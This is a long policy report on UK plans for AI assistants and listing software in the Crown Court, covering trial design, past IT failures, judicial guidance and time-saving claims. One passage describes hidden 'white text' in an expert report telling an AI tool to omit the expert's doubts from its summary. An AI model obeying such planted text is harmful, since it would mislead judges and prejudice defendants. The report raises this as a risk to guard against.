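On 8 June, the day before Lammy's announcement, the government launched the AI Growth Lab, a scheme in which regulators advise organisations developing or adopting AI products. Legal services are its first sector. The last paragraph of the Ministry's press release described the lab as a "secure, controlled setting" for legal technology companies, which sounds much like the environments the Ministry had promised for the assistants. Black Country Radio's *AI to be used in crown courts* made the two harder to tell apart by reporting that the assistants would first go into a "sandbox", a word the government also uses for the lab.

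Four regulators joined, according to the government's launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*:

- the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)
- the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates specialist property lawyers
- the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law
- the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of the legal professions.

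The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, is not on the list, although barristers would be obvious users of a Crown Court assistant.

Applications opened on 3 August 2026 and closed on 27 September. Applicants needed an innovative product that raised a regulatory question, such as one about client confidentiality or legal privilege. According to Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*, the product did not have to be ready for sale, but it had to be developed enough for regulators to discuss it usefully. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reported that the first group would have 10 to 12 participants. The government planned to choose them by 30 October, and the scheme closes on 30 July 2027.

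The lab's supervision is lighter than its name suggests. The Legal Services Board describes companies testing products in real-world conditions under regulatory supervision, but the government's grants page, *AI Growth Lab*, describes something closer to advice, with discussions of regulatory issues and clarification of existing rules. Participants get no money, no exemption from the law and no promise that regulators will overlook a breach. They also receive no approval or endorsement, so a supplier could not cite its participation as proof that its product was safe. Afterwards, the regulators will consider whether their rules need to change.

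Nothing published so far links the Crown Court assistants to the lab, including the Ministry's release and its July answer about safeguards. They could still be in it, since the SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026) lists public sector organisations among those encouraged to apply, and the government does not appear to have named the participants. But the lab was set up to help products reach the market, so the Ministry will more likely run its own trials.

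Even if the assistants went through the lab, they would still need a separate test of accuracy. Regulators could tell a developer whether a solicitor may upload a client's file, but not whether the summary would leave out that the bartender had missed the start of the fight. One of the government's three examples in *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* involves a similar problem. A conveyancing firm has an AI tool that flags problems in the documents for a house sale, and wants to assure users that common problems the tool has not flagged are absent. A good way to do this would also be useful in criminal cases, although none of the three examples involves a criminal court.

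### What a sound trial would involve

The Ministry has not published a trial design. The design below is a suggestion based on how similar tools fail. Its limits are illustrative, and the Ministry should set the actual limits before it sees any results.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | False statements, omissions, invented citations and differences between groups of defendants | An invented citation reaches a user, the assistant makes more serious errors or omissions than lawyers do, or it treats a group worse and developers cannot fix it |
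| Alongside live cases | The same errors, total time including checking, and how many errors lawyers catch | Lawyers save no time after checking, they miss more than they would without AI, or one side can see the other's material |
| Live pilot with comparison courts | Preparation time, errors that reach court, postponed trials and outcomes for different groups | The pilot courts do no better than the comparison courts, or any group of defendants does worse because of the tool |

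#### Closed cases

Evaluators would first test the assistant on finished Crown Court cases. Two experienced criminal lawyers would read each file in full and separately list the facts that a summary must include, and a third would settle any differences. In the pub case, the list would include the bartender's admission on page three that she did not see how the fight began. Evaluators could then count the listed facts that the assistant left out and any statements that the file did not support. They could test legal research in the same way, using questions with agreed answers and a few with false premises.

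Other lawyers should summarise the same files without AI, because people miss things too. The markers should not know which summaries came from the software.

A jury can reach the right verdict in a badly prepared case, so the verdict is not a reliable standard for testing the tools. A finished case file contains documents that arrived late, so evaluators should remove anything a lawyer would not have had at the time. They also need to keep the test files from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to those cases.

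The test has to be fairly large. If an assistant summarised 30 files without a serious omission, its true rate of serious omissions could still be almost 10%. After 300 files without one, the upper limit would be about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of files gives a good estimate of this limit at 95% confidence.)

Average results can hide differences between defendants. For example, an assistant might do worse with police interviews conducted through an interpreter. If it left out an important fact in 5% of cases for one group and 10% for another, evaluators would need about 435 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper test is to run the same file twice, changing only the defendant's name and other signs of ethnicity. The trial needs both tests, because the second would show whether those details change the assistant's output but not whether it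 handles interpreted interviews badly.

HMCTS's earlier assessments of its probate and divorce services showed that cases from ethnic minority users took longer to resolve, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023). In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government had carried out an equality impact assessment on expanding AI in the courts. Sackman replied in March that "appropriate equality analysis" had informed decisions and would continue to do so, according to Parallel Parliament.

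#### Alongside live cases

Live cases are messier because evidence arrives late, scans are hard to read and the prosecution may change the charge. At this stage, one lawyer would prepare a real case as usual, and a second lawyer with no role in the case would prepare it using the assistant. Only the first lawyer's work would go to court. Evaluators would time both lawyers, including the time spent checking and correcting the assistant's output.

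The second lawyer might notice something the first missed, such as a message supporting self-defence. Withholding it to protect the experiment would be indefensible, so the trial would need a rule for passing on such discoveries. It would also need safeguards for confidential defence papers.

Evaluators should test the lawyers' checking as well as the software. Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, found that official policy treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but that none of the UK evaluations she identified examined whether that oversight worked. Evaluators could plant errors in summaries of closed cases and count how many the lawyers caught in the first week and again after three months. If 5% of summaries contain a serious error and lawyers catch 80% of these errors, 1% of summaries still mislead them. If they come to trust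 the tool and catch only half, the figure rises to 2.5%, even though the software is no worse.

#### A live pilot with comparison courts

Lawyers would then rely on the assistant in real cases at a few courts. HMCTS could pair courts with similar caseloads and choose at random which one in each pair gets the software. Extra sitting days and the new listing rules would affect both courts in a pair, so a lasting difference between them would be better evidence that the assistant had helped.

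A small pilot could measure preparation time quite well, but not the effect on delay. About 25% of Crown Court trials are ineffective. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%, HMCTS would need about 3,100 trials in the pilot courts and as many in the comparison courts. Together, that is about 80% of the trials listed in the Crown Court between April and June 2026. Differences between courts would raise the number needed. A fall of that size in a two-court pilot after three months could easily be due to chance.

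Suppliers also update their models, sometimes without much notice, and an update can change the error rate. HMCTS should either keep the same version throughout the pilot or repeat the closed-case test before each update.

If a serious error gets past the lawyers and affects a hearing, HMCTS should pause the pilot at every court until it knows what caused the error. Someone outside the project team should be able to order the pause, because the team will be under pressure to continue.

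### What went wrong with Common Platform

HMCTS has been under that kind of pressure before. Andrew Thomas KC of the Criminal Bar Association responded to Lammy's plan by saying that government had wasted "hundreds of millions of pounds" on ill-judged technology projects, the Law Gazette reported. He cited Common Platform, HMCTS's case management system, as a recent example.

The National Audit Office, the government's independent spending watchdog, examined Common Platform in February 2023. By then HMCTS had spent £286 million on its criminal court reforms, including Common Platform, and had written off £22.5 million of that, spent on functions for the CPS. The two organisations had tried to replace both their existing systems with a single new one, although they recognised that this was the riskiest option. In 2021 they settled instead for a new courts system linked to the CPS's old one.

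In September 2020, Derby became the first site to use the system, and HMCTS carried out a limited evaluation there that December. It found that the system generally worked as expected, but that notifications might not always reach other criminal justice agencies. Two months later, HMCTS decided on a national rollout before it had evaluated any other site. The national rollout began in March 2021, when some of the 19 early sites had not started using the system.

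Derby's problem with notifications then appeared on a much larger scale. Between June 2021 and August 2022, Common Platform failed to send 3,011 important notifications, about 1% of the total. HMCTS examined 367 failures that might have affected justice outcomes and found that 23% had disrupted the criminal justice process. In 35 cases, a person who should have been wearing an electronic tag went without one.

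HMCTS also recorded 231 critical incidents affecting users nationally between March and October 2022. It had expected to need four temporary processes to bridge gaps with older systems, but registered more than 200, as well as 250 workarounds. Staff at several courts said they were listing fewer cases because each one took longer to process on the new system.

The weakness most relevant to the AI assistants was in the testing. HMCTS's own review found that new features had no exit criteria, the conditions for release. HMCTS had set conditions for the national rollout, such as no harm to existing services, but had not said how it would judge whether the system met them. The Ministry has likewise not said how it will judge whether the assistants meet its "high bar".

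HMCTS was also slow to accept criticism. It openly disputed staff concerns in the early months, according to Civil Service World's *HMCTS ‘consistently underestimated’ complexity of Court Reform Programme*, which reported on a parliamentary inquiry. A trial of the assistants should therefore give users a way to report errors to someone outside the project.

The comparison with Common Platform has limits. The pandemic made its rollout harder, and the National Audit Office found that the system had improved since its launch. Courts also depend on it for their records, whereas a lawyer could stop using an AI assistant and work as before. But HMCTS could count the failed notifications afterwards because the system had kept a trace of them, while nobody may ever notice that an AI summary left out a fact.

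The government does not seem to have replied to Thomas directly. Sackman had already said in March that HMCTS would need an evaluation and an approved business case, covering affordability and value for money, before using any AI tool more widely, according to Parallel Parliament. In June, HMCTS also promised in *Why we’re using AI* (2026) to start small, test and learn before expanding. Both commitments are sensible, but HMCTS also started small with Common Platform, then expanded it without waiting for the results.

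### Calls to publish the results

The Law Society called for a thorough, published evaluation that would also cover AI's wider impact on the justice system, the Law Gazette reported. The Ministry has promised to prioritise testing over speed but has not promised to publish the findings. The closest commitment is for the listing tool, for which HMCTS expects to publish an evaluation only if the tool goes beyond the current pilots.

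Sargeant found that evaluations of AI in the justice system mostly measured efficiency and how well tools performed particular tasks. She found no UK study of how AI had affected people whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Her review covered civil, family and administrative justice, but she expects the findings to apply to criminal justice too.

Developers' claims are no substitute for testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that many tools come with claims of faster processing or satisfied users that are unverified and have no published methodology. Sargeant acknowledges that a faster system can still help people. But an evaluation that looked only at speed would record the minutes a prosecutor saved on the pub case without showing whether the defendant received the CCTV footage sooner, spent less time waiting for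 trial or had longer to talk to his solicitor. Court records could show whether the wait was shorter, and interviews with defendants and their lawyers could help answer the other two questions.

Sargeant also warns that internal and supplier-led evaluations may be too optimistic. Departments mostly use commercial models whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect, but researchers can still test how they behave. The Ministry could let independent researchers run the closed-case test and publish the error rates without releasing case files. The Ministry does not appear to have responded publicly to the review.

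### Transparency records

The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the standard as a common format for explaining how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. Central government departments must follow it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The requirement applies to ministerial departments and executive agencies, according to the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), so it covers the Ministry and HMCTS.

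The listing tool probably qualifies, because a trial's date affects everyone involved. The assistants are harder to classify. One that summarises evidence for a prosecutor deciding whether to drop a charge could significantly influence that decision, but the Ministry might argue that no record is needed for one that only finds case law for barristers.

Central government departments and their agencies published 26 new algorithmic transparency records over a few months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The Ministry has published one for software that helps researchers understand how people interact with the justice system.

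Neither Crown Court tool seems to have a record. This is unsurprising for the assistants, because the requirement applies to tools already in use. It is harder to explain for the listing software, which HMCTS has been piloting since at least February, although HMCTS may not think a pilot needs a record.

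## Who is responsible for what the tools produce

Some mistakes will reach a courtroom however well HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice test the tools. The current rules mostly hold the person who used the output responsible, not the supplier. The consequences are much clearer for lawyers than for judges and court staff.

### Judges

Two documents govern how judges use AI. The first is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), last updated in October 2025. Judges are personally responsible for anything that goes out in their name. They must always read the underlying documents, check AI output before relying on it, watch for bias and keep confidential material out of public chatbots.

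The guidance lists summarising large amounts of text as a potentially useful task, but it does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. The judiciary considers AI a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify, though it may help a judge recall familiar law. This advice seems to be aimed mainly at public chatbots, and an assistant that links each statement to a judgment would partly address the objection. But for now, the guidance discourages judges from using AI for one of the main jobs the Ministry intends the assistants to do.

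The guidance also covers "white text", which is writing that software can read but a person cannot see. In the pub case, a hidden line in an expert's report could instruct an AI tool to leave the expert's doubts out of its summary, and a judge who read only the summary would not notice.

The second document is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued on 9 October 2026. It covers how the judiciary chooses and controls its tools. According to Scottish Legal News, AI may support judges' decisions but may not determine the outcome of a case. Nor may it displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every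 AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

The statement also sets out these safeguards:

- Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, have enterprise-level data protection and have no web access.
- A central steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use goes ahead. Concerns about existing tools can also go to the group.
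- The Judicial College, which trains judges, provides sessions and written guidance on AI.
- The judiciary will review its approach as the technology develops and as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks.

The judiciary drew on its own pilots, which began with lower-risk uses. The pilots covered tasks such as summaries, chronologies and document analysis, and examined how much human checking the output needed.

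The October 2025 guidance sets no penalty for a judge who ignores it. If a judge relied on a misleading summary, the defendant's main remedy would be an appeal. The Court of Appeal would ask whether the conviction was unsafe, not whether the judge had followed the AI guidance. The defendant would have to know about the summary, but judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work.

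### Court staff

The judges' guidance also applies to their clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. Judges should discuss AI with staff who use it for them, and using AI on a laptop from HMCTS or the Ministry requires an HMCTS service manager's approval. The guidance does not set penalties for staff either, so their employer would presumably treat a serious breach as a disciplinary matter.

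Listing officers answer to both the Resident Judge, who is responsible for the list, and HMCTS, which is responsible for the software and the officers' training. If an officer gave away the pub trial's slot because the listing tool wrongly marked the case as unready, the defendant's lawyers could ask the judge for an earlier date, but it is unclear who would have to explain the error to them.

The criminal justice agencies agreed that AI must assist human decisions, not replace them, and called for transparency requirements. The summary that the Judiciary of England and Wales published in July does not include the wording of those requirements or details of how they would be enforced.

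### Lawyers and the *Ayinde* ruling

Prosecution and defence lawyers have the same basic professional duties. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them. The leading ruling on how these duties apply to AI is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two civil cases together.

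In the first case, Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to give him temporary housing while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, when the law only allowed it to. When the council's solicitor could not find the cases, the law centre representing Ayinde sent a reply drafted by the barrister, dismissing the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

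The barrister denied using AI. The High Court saw two possible explanations: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but warned that their decision was not a precedent. They referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their respective regulators. They cleared a paralegal who had followed instructions.

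In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. He did legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were fake, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail, but it still referred him to the solicitors' regulator.

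The judges ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source before using them in court or in advice to a client. Suitable sources include the National Archives' judgments and reputable publishers' databases. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and courts will ask whether they have done so.

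The High Court listed the powers available when lawyers fail in these duties.

| Sanction | When it might apply |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Rarely enough by itself when a lawyer has put fake material before a court |
| Costs orders, including wasted costs | A wasted costs order requires improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused another party unnecessary expense |
| Striking out the case | Another judge had recently done this to a former solicitor who cited 25 non-existent cases |
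| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites false cases |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The most serious deliberate deception; perverting the course of justice carries a maximum of life in prison |

Some of these sanctions would work differently in the Crown Court. If a barrister cited a fake case, the judge could not strike out the defendant's denial of the crime. But Crown Court judges can make wasted costs orders and refer lawyers to their regulators. A barrister who trusted an AI assistant without checking its work would probably be negligent rather than in contempt, so a referral is the most likely outcome.

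### Mistakes since *Ayinde*

Using specialist software instead of a public chatbot is no excuse for failing to check its output. *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Grimshaw, 2026), from April 2026, concerned a solicitor whose paralegal had used several research tools, including one in the firm's commercial case management software. The cases cited all seemed to exist, but some had the wrong citation and none supported the argument. The solicitor had reviewed the paralegal's notes without verifying the authorities, and the notes ended up in the court papers with comments such as "your client was a litigant in person" still in them.

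The judge called the failure inexcusable but thought there was too little evidence of deliberate deception for contempt. He referred the solicitor and the firm's director to the regulator, although the director denied any part in the research. This case is a more relevant warning for users of the Crown Court assistants than *Ayinde*, because a well-designed research tool is more likely to misuse a real case than to invent one.

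The CPS has made a similar mistake. In a letter of 3 March 2026, it accepted that citations it had used in two people's extradition appeals were inaccurate and had probably come from AI, the Law Gazette reported. It said the critical failing was that a reviewing lawyer had not checked them properly. A junior barrister then repeated two of the wrong citations in another document. The CPS said it had not intended to mislead the court and had carried out a full internal review. Extradition hearings do not take place in the Crown Court, but CPS lawyers would be obvious users of an assistant there.

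A prosecutor's failure to disclose evidence could do more harm than a bad citation. The law places the duty of disclosure on the prosecution, so a prosecutor could not avoid it by blaming software that missed a message supporting self-defence. If the message came to light after a conviction, the Court of Appeal could quash it.

Defence lawyers face the same risk with citations, and they also have to protect what their clients tell them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* describes an American criminal investigation in which a court ruled that legal privilege did not cover a party's exchanges with a public AI platform. That ruling does not bind English courts, but a defendant who tests his version of events on a chatbot before seeing a solicitor may be taking a similar risk.

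Judges can be more lenient towards people without lawyers. The Court of Appeal accepted that a mother who represented herself had not meant to mislead it by citing non-existent cases, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025). But CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* describes a High Court case in which false AI-generated authorities accompanied repeated hopeless applications. The judge imposed substantial costs and restricted further applications.

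### Declaring the use of AI

English lawyers do not generally have to tell a court that they used AI. Under the judges' guidance, a lawyer who has used it responsibly has no reason to mention it, although this depends on the context. This makes sense for legal research, because how a lawyer found a judgment matters little once they have read it and confirmed that it supports the argument.

Evidence is different because AI can change what a witness appears to remember or an expert appears to think. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that people declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). By early November a judge had told expert witnesses to be open about using AI, according to So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses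 to be transparent about AI use* (2026). The council's recommendation does not extend to criminal trials.

At Lewes Crown Court, a judge halted a rape trial after a search of the complainant's phone showed that she had used AI to produce documents while preparing for court. The Court of Appeal permitted the prosecution's appeal against that decision, according to So (2026), in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*. The defence may have good reason to ask whether AI shaped a witness's account, but the search in this case was "broad and intrusive", and fear of a similar search could discourage other complainants. A short declaration of AI use when a witness makes a statement might avoid some of these searches.

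### The line between helping and deciding

Lammy described the plan as "augmentation", with judgment left to humans. Baroness Carr said AI could do the laundry so that judges could do the art. Both descriptions suit tasks like typing up a hearing or putting dates in order, but they are less useful for tasks that look administrative yet affect the result.

An AI summary might say that a bartender saw the defendant strike another man, but leave out that she missed the start of the fight. When the judge decides whether the jury can hear about the defendant's previous conviction, one consideration is the strength of the other evidence, because a conviction should not be used to strengthen a weak case. The omission makes the prosecution's case look stronger, so the judge may be more willing to admit the conviction. The judge still makes the decision, but it is partly based on a summary that left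 out relevant evidence.

Judges already read summaries written by people, including ones the prosecution writes to support its case, and an AI summary might be more balanced. But the defence sees the prosecution's summary and can correct it, while it may never see one that an AI tool has prepared privately for the judge. Sharing the AI summary with both sides would let the defence point out the missing sentence. Judges should also notice the omission if they follow the rule that they must read the underlying documents, though following it fully would take up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

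With the listing tool, the effect is more direct. Suppose one courtroom is free, the tool gives the pub trial a 55% chance of going ahead and a burglary trial 85%, and the listing officer chooses the burglary. The score was one piece of information among several if the officer first considered which defendant was in custody and which witnesses would suffer most from a delay, but if the officer always picks the higher number, the tool's score effectively determines who waits.

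Carr's examples of how AI could help with the backlog included finding out which cases are ready. Computers can help with this because it is partly a factual question. But choosing which ready case goes first involves judgment, and the judiciary treats listing as a judicial function. The October statement's ban on AI displacing judicial discretion should therefore cover listing as well as rulings in court. HMCTS could check whether AI is displacing that discretion by recording how often listing officers depart from the tool's suggestions and why. If they almost never do, the suggestions may be excellent or the officers may have stopped thinking about them, so HMCTS would also need to review a sample of the officers' choices.

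### Why a second reader may not help

People tend to accept a computer's answer too readily, which researchers call automation bias. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI*, American guidelines for judges warn of this risk and of favouring AI answers that match what a judge already believes. The second risk may be greater in criminal cases, where a prosecutor who already thinks the defendant is guilty has little reason to question a summary that supports that view.

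Court cases offer some evidence that professional checks fail. *AI will hallucinate*, by the consultant Letts, reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York court in April 2026 for AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist. The firm already had AI policies, training and oversight. Letts also cites a public database of more than 1,350 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. This total does not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers catch before filing. Some of the lawyers may also have been careless from the start rather than misled by the software's confidence.

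A second reader adds little protection if each person assumes that somebody else has read the judgments. In some cases, somebody did look at the work. The CPS had a reviewing lawyer, and the solicitor in *Rodney* read the notes before they went to court. In Al-Haroun's case, a barrister saw the documents and advised against the application, but the solicitor's counsel told the High Court that the barrister had not pointed out the fake citations. Szaniszlo reports in *Judge finds barrister relied on ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases* that another barrister, acting for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum, cited some real cases that he "appeared to know nothing" about.

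Andrew Thomas KC of the Criminal Bar Association has called for judges, criminal lawyers and investigators to learn how to use AI safely, the Law Gazette reported. He sees education as key to making sure everyone understands AI's limits. The Judicial College already trains judges, but the Ministry's plan would give the assistants to many people whom the college does not train. Sullivan & Cromwell's experience suggests that general training will not be enough. Users would probably learn more from practising on case files with known errors, particularly omissions, and seeing which ones they missed.

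### Can a ministry supply tools to independent judges?

The Ministry of Justice wants to reduce the backlog, and the CPS prosecutes on behalf of the state. Software from the Ministry could therefore give the government influence over judges without anyone ordering them to do anything. For example, if the listing tool's settings put filling courtrooms ahead of reducing the harm that delay causes, that could change which defendants wait. Officials might also be able to see from the software's logs which documents a judge had opened and which questions they had asked.

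The opposing argument is that the government already pays for judges' courtrooms, computers and staff. The Lady Chief Justice is also responsible by law for allocating work within the courts, and the steering group gives judges a say before new AI reaches them. Leaving judges to buy their own software could make them more dependent on private suppliers. Guidelines drafted at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, call for courts' AI tools to be under public control and for judicial power to belong only to the courts. Margaret Satterthwaite, a UN expert on judicial independence, has also urged states to keep judges in control of AI in the courts, according to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025).

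Who controls the settings matters more than who pays for the software. The Ministry can fund a listing tool without threatening judges' independence if senior judges approve how it ranks cases and can see when the method changes. The steering group assesses new products and new uses, but it is unclear whether it would have to approve a supplier's update to an approved tool, which could also change the tool's results. The legal assistants raise fewer such problems if only lawyers use them.

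### Does a defendant have a right to know?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees defendants a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, adequate time and facilities to prepare their defence, and the right to question the witnesses against them. It was written long before modern AI, so it is debatable how far it entitles a defendant to learn about a court's software.

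The case for disclosure is that people cannot challenge an error they don't know about. A defendant held for an extra four months because of a low readiness score cannot correct the missing form that caused it unless someone tells them about the score. If prosecutors have better software than the defence, that could also weaken the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case. Courts elsewhere have gone further than those in England and Wales. According to Cruz Marcelo, the Philippine judiciary's framework requires users, in appropriate cases, to disclose the tool and its version, its purpose and how much they relied on it. They must also confirm that they have kept the output in case of a later inquiry.

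Opponents of routine disclosure can point out that judges give reasons for their important rulings, and a defendant can appeal against a bad reason wherever it came from. Judges do not have to disclose their notes or their discussions with a clerk. Routine disclosure could lead to long arguments about software that made no difference to the case, when the courts are already short of time. It could also reveal the defence's strategy if it covered a defence lawyer's questions to the software.

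These objections are strongest for legal research, because either side can look up a case that the other cites or the judge relies on. They are weaker for a summary of the evidence or a readiness score, which may influence a decision without appearing in the judge's reasons. Courts could keep copies of these summaries and scores and show them to the parties when they might have affected a ruling or a trial date, after removing anything the parties are not entitled to see. Defence lawyers' own searches should stay private, as their notes do now.

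## Whether the tools would save time and shorten the backlog

Lammy promoted his June plan by citing "thousands of days of admin work" that AI had already saved. The only published figure behind the claim is the Ministry of Justice's estimate that Justice Transcribe could free up 18,750 calendar days a year for probation officers. That estimate does not cover the Crown Court.

### Where the 18,750 days come from

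The Ministry of Justice seems to have reached the figure of 18,750 calendar days by counting each day as 24 hours, which is an unusual way to measure office work. Its *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published the day before Lammy's announcement, forecasts that the tool will cut the workload of staff who manage offenders' sentences by about 450,000 hours a year. Dividing 450,000 by 24 gives exactly 18,750.

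At 7.4 hours per working day, the forecast of 450,000 hours comes to about 60,800 days. A reader who took the 18,750 days for working days would get only 138,750 hours, less than a third of the forecast. Dunton (2026), in *Lammy*, reported the minister as saying that AI was already on course to save tens of thousands of staff days a year. That is consistent with the 60,800 figure, but it makes a forecast sound like a result. Shared among the roughly 12,000 probation officers who have the tool, 450,000 hours is about 43 minutes a week each.

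The Ministry describes the forecast as a modelled estimate, "not a measure of observed time saved". It has not published the model's assumptions about how many officers adopt the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time they save at each one, but it based its other figures on a saving of ten minutes per meeting.

| Meetings summarised since 7 October 2025 | Number | Hours saved, at ten minutes each |
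|---|---|---|
| To 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| To 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,000 |
| To 29 July 2026 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 |
| To 14 September 2026 | 1,500,000 | 250,000 |

The Ministry published the first three estimates of hours, and the last applies the same assumption to its latest count of meetings. If the forecast also assumes a saving of ten minutes per meeting, it requires 2.7 million meetings a year. Officers summarised about 700,000 between 2 June and 14 September, a rate of roughly 2.5 million a year, so that number of meetings looks reasonable. The assumed ten-minute saving matters more, because at five minutes, 2.5 million meetings would save about 205,000 hours, less than half of the forecast.

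The Ministry of Justice warned in February that its figure of 25,000 hours saved was only illustrative, because it ignored differences in the meetings, in how officers used the tool and in the quality of the summaries. Ministers later left out this warning, and the Ministry's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes Lammy as saying that the trials had saved 25,000 hours. The Ministry later told Parliament that the tool had saved around 130,000 hours, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*.

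### What users report and what anyone has measured

Probation officers rate Justice Transcribe highly. By June they had left more than 63,000 reviews in the app, with an average of 4.7 stars out of five. That is about one review for every 13 meetings, and the Ministry of Justice cautions that reviewers may not represent all users.

The Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI* reports that an earlier pilot in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales cut the time spent taking notes by 75%, but it gives no sample size and does not explain whether anyone timed the officers or just asked them. One officer described having ten appointments in a day and, for the first time, finishing every note that same day, then leaving at 8pm. Officers who work such long days may use the time they save to go home earlier or catch up on old work, which is good for them but does not produce the same gain as extra supervision.

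In October the National Audit Office published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the tool, as a practical example for other public bodies. Staff reported that they spent less time writing, kept better records and engaged more with the people they supervised, according to Scottish Legal News. The figure of 450,000 hours was still given as an estimate.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, spent three months testing Draft One, a product that writes police reports from body camera audio. Its supplier, Axon, claimed that it halved the time officers spent on reports. The police found that it saved no time and did not keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Justice Transcribe also turns speech into a written record, but a probation note has to meet different demands from a police report, so the Anchorage result may not apply to it. A controlled timing study of Justice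 Transcribe would show whether it saves time.

The evidence on general office assistants is similar. In late 2024 about 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial at about the same time and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. People may overestimate how long a task would have taken without AI, or use the time saved for work that adds little. The Ministry of Justice is still evaluating its use of Copilot and ChatGPT and has given no figures for time saved.

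The Ministry has nevertheless expanded its transcription tools. The one for immigration and asylum judges, which was still being trialled in June, is now in use across that chamber. The Ministry is also piloting a tool in the courts that drafts notes of interviews for pre-sentence reports, in which probation staff advise judges on sentencing. This tool is the most direct way transcription could affect the Crown Court backlog. Official statistics count a case as completed only when every offence in it is complete, so a late report that delays sentencing may keep a case open after the trial.

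### How many more cases the court would have to complete

The size of the backlog follows from simple arithmetic:

*open cases at the end = open cases at the start + cases received − cases completed*

The Ministry of Justice's figures for 2025 show 74,472 open cases at the start of the year, 120,693 cases received and 114,490 completed, which would leave 80,675 open at the end. The published total is 80,462, which is 213 lower because the Ministry counts the open cases on its system instead of calculating them.

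A tool can therefore shorten the backlog only if it helps the court complete more cases or reduces the number that arrive. For example, to cut the backlog by 10,000 cases in three years, the court would have to complete about 3,333 more cases than it received each year. The number of extra cases it would have to complete, compared with now, depends on whether cases arrive at last year's rate or at this spring's slower rate.

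| Cases per year | At the 2025 rate | At the April–June 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 120,693 | 112,936 |
| Completed | 114,490 | 111,348 |
| Completions needed | 124,026 | 116,269 |
| Increase needed | 9,536 (8.3%) | 4,921 (4.4%) |

The last column multiplies one quarter by four, which ignores any seasonal pattern, but it still shows why the backlog has almost stopped rising. The court received 6% fewer cases in April to June 2026 than in an average quarter of 2025, and completed 3% fewer. The improvement came from the fall in new cases, and it would disappear if the police and prosecutors started sending more cases to court.

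Reaching the target would still leave about 71,000 open cases, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2019.

### What limits the number of completed cases

A jury trial needs a judge, a courtroom, court staff, a barrister for each side and a case that is ready. The scarcest of these limits how many trials can be heard. Suppose a court can hear 50 trials a month but the lawyers can prepare only 45. If AI assistants let the lawyers prepare 55, the court can still hear only 50, so preparing ten more trials adds only five hearings. If the lawyers could already prepare 50, the assistants would not increase the number of trials heard.

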